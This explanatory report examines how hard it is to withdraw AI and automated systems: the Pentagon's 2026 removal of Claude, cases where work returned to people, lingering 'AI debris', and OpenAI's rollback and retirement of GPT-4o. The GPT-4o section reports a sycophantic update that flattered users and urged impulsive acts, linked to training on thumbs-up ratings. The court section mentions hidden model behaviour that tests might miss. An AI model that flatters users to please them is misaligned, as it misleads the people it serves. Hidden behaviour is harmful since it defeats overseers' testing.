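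Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it disappeared. A business could have rebuilt its product around the model in that time, but it could hardly have dismissed the staff who used to do the work or forgotten how to manage without it. Older Claude models also stayed available throughout, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the previous week. Switching was therefore about as easy as it ever gets. The episode shows that a company can stop a model on its own servers for every customer within hours when a government threatens it with penalties, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to remove a system that people have come to depend on. An order covering every Claude model, including those already built into customers' products, would have been a much harder test.

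## How hard was it for the Pentagon to remove Claude?

The US Department of Defense took about seven months to remove Claude, a month longer than it had allowed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and contractors had built it into their software. Removing it was therefore a much harder test than the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which customers had used for only three days. The Pentagon and its contractors also had to remove Claude themselves. Anthropic had turned off Fable 5, but according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems.

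### The contract dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Pentagon officials answered that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses (Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military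 confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The two sides said they opposed roughly the same uses, but they disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should forbid them.

### From the order to the last system

The dates of the orders and rulings below come from the California court, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon's reports of its progress come from Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) and 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), which relays BBC reporting.

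| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gives the Pentagon six months to phase it out |
| 3 March | The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally determines that Claude is a "supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
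| 26 March | The California court temporarily blocks Trump's order and one of Hegseth's two designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 2 September | The 180 days run out |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90% of the work has moved to other models |
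| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The California court dates the removal order to 5 March, which would move the deadline by a day. 정 says the delay was about two months and attributes it to how many systems contained Claude. But 5 October is only 33 days after the deadline, so the delay was closer to one month.

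Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of that week. These dates don't show how much staff's work suffered, and the health department was still telling staff on 2 March to find out what depended on Claude. But an agency whose employees mostly open a chatbot in a browser can cut off access by blocking a web address, while the Pentagon had Claude inside other software on classified networks.

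### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The California case concerned one of them, section 3252, a procurement law that covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would do this, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it.

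The D.C. Circuit case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny reports that two of the three judges held that the government did not have to show a bad motive. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law, but they disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" required deliberate subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

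The judges also considered whether Anthropic could switch Claude off. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's concern about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely.

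That reply identifies a real dependence, but one that would take effect slowly. The Pentagon tests each new version before approving it, so it could have kept the old one while it looked for another supplier. Tests might miss behaviour that a developer had deliberately hidden, but they might also miss it in models from OpenAI or Google. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on a lack of trust in the company.

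Neither case was about whether the Pentagon could stop using Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier, and the March injunction expressly allowed it to switch. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the move. The designations mattered because they affected the Pentagon's contractors as well as its own purchases. The Pentagon had the authority and the technical means to remove Claude, so the remaining obstacles were cost, time and the willingness of its staff.

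### Four jobs, from minutes to months

Installing a different model was the easiest part. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir, the defence software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, who said it was "simple to swap out the models". The magazine reported that a swap takes minutes. Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to supply models for classified networks.

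On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department would need more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

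Contractors also had to rewrite prompts and workflows. Militaries use Palantir's Maven Smart System for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Two people familiar with the system told Jeans and Stone of Reuters in March that it used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Reuters later reported, in a story carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. Neither report includes an estimate of how long this would take.

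Some of those workflows might have needed little change. A program that Claude wrote can keep running after Claude is removed, as the trading programs described earlier did during outages. But a prompt that asks Claude to summarise an intelligence report needs testing with the new model, and probably rewriting. It was also unclear whether contractors could keep what Claude had already produced. Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products that contained work done with Anthropic's help. The job would have been far larger if contractors had also had to remove all the code Claude had written.

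The longest estimate was for recertification, the security approval that software needs before it can run on military or classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters it could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. An unnamed contractor said it could take months. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on these networks "takes months and months and months".

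Under Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months, the Pentagon would have finished between March and September 2027. By its own account, it had moved 90% of the work in a little over six months. The estimate had some basis, since Anthropic's vetting for its Top Secret facility clearance had taken 18 months. But Saunders was describing the replacement of a whole system, and the Pentagon may have kept much of its software and changed only the model inside it. Officials may also have approved software faster than usual because they had a direct order from the defence secretary. If they did so by checking less, some faults that a normal review would have caught will appear later.

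Nobody gave a figure for retraining users, although Scientific American expected it to take much longer than changing the model. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and people who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This would make automation bias slightly more likely at first, especially among the heaviest users, who had built the most around Claude.

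### Staff who hoped Claude would come back

Some staff delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. This was reasonable for someone who thought a settlement likely, since an office that switched quickly might have to switch back. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's determination, Michael was still telling Amodei by email that they were "very close". But delay made the deadline harder to meet. Other staff complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

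Most of the people who described the removal as wasteful spoke anonymously, and many had reasons to resist it. IT staff had only recently persuaded military users to try AI, and developers stood to lose agents they had built. Their complaints are good evidence that the change was unpopular, but weaker evidence of what it cost. Saunders called the cost "substantial" but gave no amount.

Michael had the opposite incentive, because he had written the memo that justified the designation. On 10 September he told reporters that the transition had "been great". He said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. An IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Newer versions might explain some of the difference, but neither of them offered measurements.

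Michael's account of the pace is also hard to check. According to Vincent, he said all the Maven work had moved "months ago" but gave no date. Some parts of the military moved sooner than others, since the Marine Corps said on 20 March that it would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael did not say what his 90% was a percentage of, and the remaining 10% may have included the systems that were hardest to move.

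The government was also adopting a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency began deploying in April, according to news reports cited by the Northern District of California. The agency is part of the Defense Department, whose removal order covered all of its systems. Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as a sign that it did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. That interest also suggests that officials were prepared to make exceptions for a model when they thought no other model could match it.

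### Most of the work stayed automated

Claude's work went mainly to other AI models. According to Michael, ChatGPT and Grok took over much of what Claude had done in Maven. On 31 August the Pentagon also added both to GenAI.mil, its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The seven months therefore measure how long it took to substitute other models for Claude, and give little indication of how long the Pentagon would need to return the same work to people.

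An official told Reuters that staff had in some cases gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a job they had previously given to Claude. They could do this because the Pentagon had used Claude for less than two years, and the people who knew the old method still worked there. The official did not say how much slower it was or how long it lasted. It may have been only a stopgap until another model arrived.

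The Pentagon also had advantages that most organisations lack. It could keep Claude running for months while it prepared the replacements, three large companies wanted the work, and its secretary could order everyone to cooperate. According to Kahn, the military used Claude more like a chatbot on top of existing software than as an agent acting on its own, and had not connected it to weapons. An organisation that had let Claude run a process from start to finish would have had more to rebuild.

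The Pentagon had made removing Claude harder by depending on one supplier. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. Michael said this would have been a mistake even without the quarrel with Anthropic, because any single model might fall behind its rivals. If a second model had already been approved, the Pentagon could have skipped much of the certification and started testing prompts in March.

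### Could Claude return?

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's petition says the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

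Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would not have to take Claude back. Reuters found contractors debating whether to dismantle their Claude systems in a way that would allow a quick return. Contractors who did this would have less to rebuild. The others would have to adapt their prompts again, from ChatGPT or Grok to a newer Claude, and put the result through another security review.

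## When have organisations gone back to human judgement, and what did it take?

The Pentagon gave most of Claude's work to other AI models. Some organisations have instead returned automated work to people. Most of the well-documented examples are government systems for benefits, policing or child protection, and many of those used fixed rules or simple statistics. They are still useful evidence, because a caseworker who takes over from a formula needs much the same time, records and training as one who takes over from a language model.

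### Two studies of cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. They asked experts for examples, searched news reports and official documents, and found 61. They then studied 12 cases in depth, using documents and 23 interviews.

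Only 31 of the 61 systems had gone into full use, so the list contains about 30 examples of removing a working system. Governments dropped nine others after a trial and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any official use.

Most cancellations had several causes. In 31 of the 61 cases, officials doubted that the system worked. Criticism or protest from civil society contributed to 26, media investigations to 24, legal action to 19, and officials' own concerns about privacy or fairness to 13. Outside pressure mattered more once a system was running. Of the 31 systems in full use, 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge.

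In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, some of which were companies' products. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order. People learn that a system exists or does harm (discovery), gather evidence about it (diagnosis) and publicise what they find (dissemination). The owner then responds to critics (dialogue) and chooses whether to repair, keep or abandon the system (decision). The last phase (death) covers what happens after an owner abandons it.

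In Arkansas, a new algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. One of them asked the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment. Nobody at the state could explain the cut, and officials resisted the campaign against the algorithm until a court struck it down three years later. The state then scrambled to create a new process and train human assessors.

Other owners acted much faster. Oregon had been testing a tool for screening child welfare reports for four years and decided to drop it two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, and that court cases and regulators' orders took much longer. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement. Owners abandoned consumer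 products faster than systems that officials used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone chatbots were also easier to abandon than algorithms that other processes depended on.

An owner can abandon an algorithm without returning its work to people, so neither study's total is the number of returns to human judgement. Comparing individual cases helps show what such a return takes.

### Six cases compared

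| System | What triggered the change | How long it took | Known cost | Were the people still there? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Anger at lowered grades | Four days | Higher grades than in earlier years | Yes, and they had already decided | Mostly teachers' grades |
| YouTube's moderation, 2020 | Reviewers could return after software had removed too much | About six months | 161,000 videos removed and later restored in one quarter | Yes, at home | Software with more human review |
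| Australia's Robodebt | Legal challenges | Nearly four years | A$751 million in refunds, plus compensation | Some | Far fewer debts, with more evidence for each |
| Indiana's welfare contract with IBM | Wrongful refusals and delays | Three years | A decade of litigation | Many, but working for a contractor | Local caseworkers and some of the new technology |
| Klarna's customer service | Customers wanted to reach a person | Over a year | Not published | Some | AI with more human agents |
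| Commonwealth Bank's customer service | A union challenge and busy phone lines | Weeks | 45 salaries | Yes | The same staff |

Only YouTube, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank used AI. England's grades came from a statistical formula and Robodebt's debts from an averaging calculation. Indiana's system consisted mostly of call centres, scanned documents and software that passed tasks between workers.

The table mainly lists the costs of the harm. It doesn't include the cost of rebuilding a human process, which an organisation thinking of going back to human judgement would most need to know.

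### When the human decision already existed

In 2020 the government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a formula that kept the ranking but changed the grades to fit the school's past results and the current students' earlier attainment. Suppose a teacher gave A grades to six students in a class of 20, but the formula predicted only three As. The students ranked fourth to sixth would get a B, however good their work was. Ofqual kept the teachers' grades for classes of fewer than five because there was too little data to use the formula.

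Students received these grades on Thursday 13 August. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) reports that 39% of A-level grades were lower than the teacher's, and that one student in ten lost at least three grades in total. On Monday 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give every student the higher of the two grades. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the process had caused more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve (UK government, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*).

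The change to teachers' grades took four days because the exam boards already had them. If teachers had submitted only rankings, they would have had to grade hundreds of thousands of entries during the summer holidays, after students had seen the formula's grades. The grades were also a single batch of decisions, so nobody had to keep a human process running afterwards.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia could reverse its job cuts quickly for a similar reason, as the workers had hardly had time to leave, let alone lose their skills. In July 2025 the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The workers' union challenged the decision, saying that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. The following month the bank reversed the cuts and called them an "error", as Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut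 for AI* (2026) recounts. It did not announce that it was withdrawing the bot.

### When people had to rebuild the process

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, reporting no income. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat them as having earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, and demand money back. The person then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

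Redden and colleagues found that Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for nearly four years despite official reviews, press coverage and legal challenges. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case and stopped raising debts based on income averaging alone. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded that money and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

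Staff could not have taken over Robodebt's caseload. Before automation the department had checked about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, and the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. The government instead stopped making most of these decisions. Few people thought this a loss, because the extra decisions had been unreliable. An agency that had automated necessary work, such as deciding new benefit claims, could not stop doing it.

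Indiana did have to keep deciding claims. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to move welfare applications from local offices to call centres and a website. About 1,500 state employees moved to ACS, one of IBM's contractors. Caseworkers were no longer responsible for a case from beginning to end, and a missing document could lead to a refusal for "failure to cooperate". In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports that the state refused more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

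Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, cancelled the state's contract with IBM in October 2009. The state returned cases to caseworkers in local offices but kept the call centres and electronic files. ACS stayed on, so many of the people who knew the work remained. The state and IBM then sued each other, and the dispute continued for years after the new system was running. The courts eventually ordered IBM to pay a net $78 million.

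### Companies that hired people and kept the AI

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and sends many of them to human reviewers. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) describes the choice the company faced when it sent reviewers home in March 2020. It could examine only as much as the remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave some harmful videos up, or let software remove more videos without review, which would also take down some harmless ones. It chose to remove more. Tubefilter (2020) reports that removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, and that YouTube was bringing back more reviewers by September.

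The share of successful appeals doubled from 25% to 50%. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts appeals at 166,000 in the first quarter and 325,000 in the second, just under 3% of removals in both quarters. Since users were about as likely to appeal as before and twice as likely to win, the software was probably making more mistakes per removal than the usual mix of software and people. YouTube knowingly accepted some of these mistakes by tolerating lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. It also limited the harm to users by not normally issuing strikes, which can lead to users losing their channels, for videos removed without human review.

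YouTube partly went back to human judgement. It sent its returning reviewers to the areas where it thought they would make the most difference, and kept using software for the searching.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a weaker example. It introduced an AI customer service assistant in early 2024 and said it did the work of 700 people. In 2025 Finextra reported that Klarna was "rowing back" and hiring human agents, because customers often wanted to talk to a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, denied that the project had failed and said AI was taking on more of the work (OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*). Customer Experience Dive reports that the AI handles easy questions, while Klarna offers human help as a "VIP experience" and recruits some of its own customers to work flexible hours as agents.

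The later figures mostly support Siemiatkowski. By November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Klarna has an interest in making its AI look successful, but its workforce also kept shrinking, from more than 7,000 in 2022 to fewer than 3,000 by February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Klarna added people for the conversations that AI handled badly while automating more of the rest.

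Surveys of rehiring have the same ambiguity. In a Robert Half survey reported by Information Age, almost one in three hiring managers in the United States and Canada who had cut a role mainly because of AI later rehired for the same or a similar one. Robert Half is a recruitment company, so it earns money when employers hire. One of the most common reasons for rehiring was that the AI needed more supervision than expected, so some of the people rehired are probably checking the AI's work rather than doing the old job. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites some studies that give a figure of about a third, but that figure includes companies that only regretted replacing people.

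Ford has made one of the larger recent investments in human expertise. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company hired 350 experienced engineers over three years, some of them former employees and others from its suppliers. They train younger staff, review designs every week and reprogram AI tools that had worked badly. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before.

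Ford also uses more than 1,000 cameras with AI to inspect parts at 33 plants, so the improvement can't be credited to the engineers alone. Ford still expects more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs this year. But its hiring does show that an organisation can regain experience by recruiting people who have it while they are still available. Ford might have found far fewer of them after another 20 years of automated design.

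### Did returning to people improve the results?

The exam reversal solved the immediate problem but made grades harder to compare with those of other years. Figures from Noden and colleagues imply that the formula gave an A or A* to about 27% of entries and teachers gave one to about 38%. One of the formula's main purposes was to prevent such a jump. The government also removed limits on university admissions, because many more students now had the grades they needed. In 2021 teachers decided the grades without a formula, and the share of A and A* grades in the UK rose to almost 45%. It returned to near its pre-pandemic level only in 2023, after exams had resumed.

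Nobody can tell whether the teachers or the formula graded a particular student more accurately, because that student never sat the exam. The formula kept grades consistent from year to year but could penalise a strong student at a school with weak past results. The teachers knew their students but had no common standard across thousands of schools. An organisation that goes back to human judgement often brings back the old inconsistencies, which may have been a good reason to automate.

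It is much clearer that returning to human judgement reduced mistakes in the case of Robodebt, since the scheme had no lawful basis for many of the debts. Evidence from the other cases is thin, because organisations seldom measure how well people did the work before automation and have little reason to run a careful comparison after a scandal. YouTube's appeals are among the better evidence, but they cover only people who complained.

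### The cases that never become public

The known cases are a poor guide to how often attempts to return to human judgement succeed. Redden and colleagues could list only systems that experts knew about or that public documents mentioned, and they acknowledge their list may be incomplete. Johnson and colleagues selected campaigns with enough public evidence to reconstruct what happened, so their figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate.

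Some of the missing cases were probably easy and led to no lawsuits or headlines, as when a manager switches off a disappointing tool and staff go back to their old spreadsheet. Others were probably too hard to attempt. An agency that privately concludes it no longer has the staff to replace a system may never announce that it considered doing so.

The known cases are also easier than many future ones will be, because people who could make the judgements were still available. Teachers had already graded their students, YouTube still employed its reviewers, and many of Indiana's caseworkers had only changed employer. Most of the 12 cases that Redden and colleagues studied in depth lasted six years or less, so people who knew the old methods were usually still nearby. None of the six cases in the table, and no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026, closely resembles the benefits office, which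 must keep deciding claims after losing most of its caseworkers. Arkansas, which had to create a new process after its court defeat, is one of the closest, but its algorithm had run for only about three years.

### Horizon: faulty but still in use

An organisation can keep using a system even after serious faults in it have been proved in court, as the Post Office did with Horizon. Horizon is conventional accounting software from Fujitsu, without any AI. It records sales and cash in thousands of British post offices, many of which independent subpostmasters run. When it wrongly showed that money was missing, the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay it and prosecuted many of them. Hundreds were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026).

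The magazine Computer Weekly published subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that faults in the system could cause false shortfalls. The Post Office then tried to build its own replacement, but by 2024 the estimated cost had risen from about £180 million to about £1.1 billion. The Post Office later dropped this plan and decided to buy an existing system. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported on 30 June that the contract was still unsigned, six and a half years after the ruling.

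Replacing Horizon has been difficult even though nobody is asking the Post Office to go back to paper accounts. Every branch needs a working till, and customers expect to pay bills and withdraw cash there. A new system therefore has to connect to outside companies such as banks and work in thousands of shops without interrupting their business. Replacing one system with another is not always the easy option, although changing the AI model behind a summarising tool is trivial compared with replacing Horizon.

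The Post Office could have prevented the worst of the harm without replacing Horizon, by keeping it as a till but no longer treating its figures as proof of theft. This would have restored human judgement where a mistake could send someone to prison, though the Post Office would have had to investigate each shortfall properly. English courts made the problem worse by presuming that a computer was working correctly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, which a subpostmaster without access to Fujitsu's records could rarely do.

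*Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that the Horizon scandal had led to more than £1.7 billion in redress by October 2026, with 87% of claims settled. That is more than the £1.1 billion estimate for the abandoned replacement. Replacing Horizon in 2019 would have avoided little of the redress, because most of it is for earlier harm, but taking the complaints seriously in the early 2000s could have avoided much of it.

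### What remains after a system stops

A caseworker who takes over from software inherits its records and routines. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) calls these lasting effects "debris" and divides them into six kinds, each with a question for identifying it. The examples from the benefits office are hypothetical.

| Kind of debris | Question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? | A new application shows "previously refused" |
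| Procedural | Does the workflow still assume the system's output? | The form has no space for describing bad days |
| Capability | Could staff do the old task competently today? | Few people can judge a claim from the doctor's letters |
| Equity | Are identifiable people still suffering from past decisions? | A claimant still has the debts that a wrongful refusal caused |
| Accountability | Is a named person responsible for repairs? | The office and its supplier each blame the other |
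| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the institution? | People with valid claims do not apply |

Data debris, the records a faulty system leaves behind, can lead to the same errors after the system is switched off. A caseworker who sees "previously refused" may examine the new application more suspiciously, without knowing that faulty software made the first decision. If the office later buys another AI tool and its developer trains it on the old files, the new model may learn to refuse the same people.

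Frimpong gives the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as the better documented of two examples. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom went into debt after having to repay large sums. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, more than a year after the authority stopped using the algorithm. The government promised €30,000 to each wrongly accused family, but official reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payment.

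The other example is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it penalised women. Frimpong accepts that no public evidence shows whether the tool continued to influence Amazon's recruiters, and so only infers that it left debris there. The paper offers a way to look for these effects but does not measure how common or severe they are. Some of what remains can be useful, like the electronic files that Indiana chose to keep.

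Johnson and colleagues found that most organisations did not reconsider a system's past decisions after abandoning it, so employers left rejected CVs unread and officials left child welfare investigations closed. Court-ordered compensation may reach only those who sued. Arkansas had to pay $460,000 to three people, while hundreds of others whose care it had cut got nothing. Michigan's unemployment agency, which had used software to accuse people of fraud from 2013 to 2015, did later re-examine about 22,000 of those decisions and found that 93% were wrong.

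Abandoned software can also return under another name. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, later acquired some of Geolitica's technology.

Distrust can spread to systems that had nothing to do with the original failure. After England abandoned the algorithm it had used to set exam grades, Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would avoid useful statistical models for fear of a backlash. Whether that caution is harmful depends on how good the avoided models would have been.

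Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing an AI system. An organisation would first preserve the system's outputs and decision logs, then check its records for contamination, review its workflows, test what staff can still do, offer redress and name someone responsible for the remaining problems. Frimpong doubts that many organisations would do this voluntarily, because the evidence they produced could be used against them in court. Regulators or large customers could require it, and the law could protect people who report failures honestly, as it does to some extent in aviation.

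The order of these steps matters for the benefits office. If technicians delete the software's logs on the day they switch it off, the auditor may never be able to identify all the claimants the software wrongly refused.

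## Why is it hard to change or withdraw a product that millions of people use?

When the benefits office removes its software, it has one workforce to retrain and one set of files to check, but a company that changes a consumer product affects strangers who use it for purposes the company never planned. Even an update can take away something users rely on, because the new version usually replaces the old one.

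A small percentage of users can also be a lot of people. If an update improved ChatGPT for 99% of its 1.2 billion weekly users and made it worse for the other 1%, 12 million people would be worse off, more than the population of Sweden.

### GPT-4o's rollback, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 as its flagship model. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI had given users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings too much weight in training. Users' approval therefore helped cause the fault, so it is an unreliable guide to what is good for them.

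OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o on 28 April. By the next day it had finished for free users and hoped to finish for paying users within hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, so a rollback can be quick even at that scale. It helped that the faulty version was three days old, because few people had grown attached to it and users already knew the model that replaced it.

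Removing GPT-4o itself was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users without warning. Yiwen Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It brought the model back as an option for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

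Users who got GPT-4o back still couldn't always use it. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Someone who valued GPT-4o for such conversations could therefore lose it during one.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier promised ample notice, according to Nairametrics (2026). In the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners complained that 15 days was not "plenty". Business and education customers could keep using the model for another seven weeks in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. For everyone else, existing conversations continued with newer models.

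This time OpenAI did not give way. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports that the campaign to save GPT-4o was still going eight months later. One supporter was now proposing that OpenAI release it as an open-weight model. The company would then not have to pay to run GPT-4o, but it could not recall the model if it later proved dangerous.

### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), writing in Fortune, put this at about 100,000 people, which is 0.1% of 100 million users. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* put it at roughly 800,000, which is 0.1% of 800 million. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users that February, so the higher figure is probably closer if the percentage refers to everyone who uses ChatGPT.

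The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. Only paying customers had been able to select it since August, but the figure apparently includes free users. If about one user in 12 paid, as in OpenAI's latest figures, roughly 1.2% of paying customers chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is still a small minority, and a company could reasonably decide to use its computing capacity for the other 99%. But people who have chosen an old model every day for six months are likely to miss it most.

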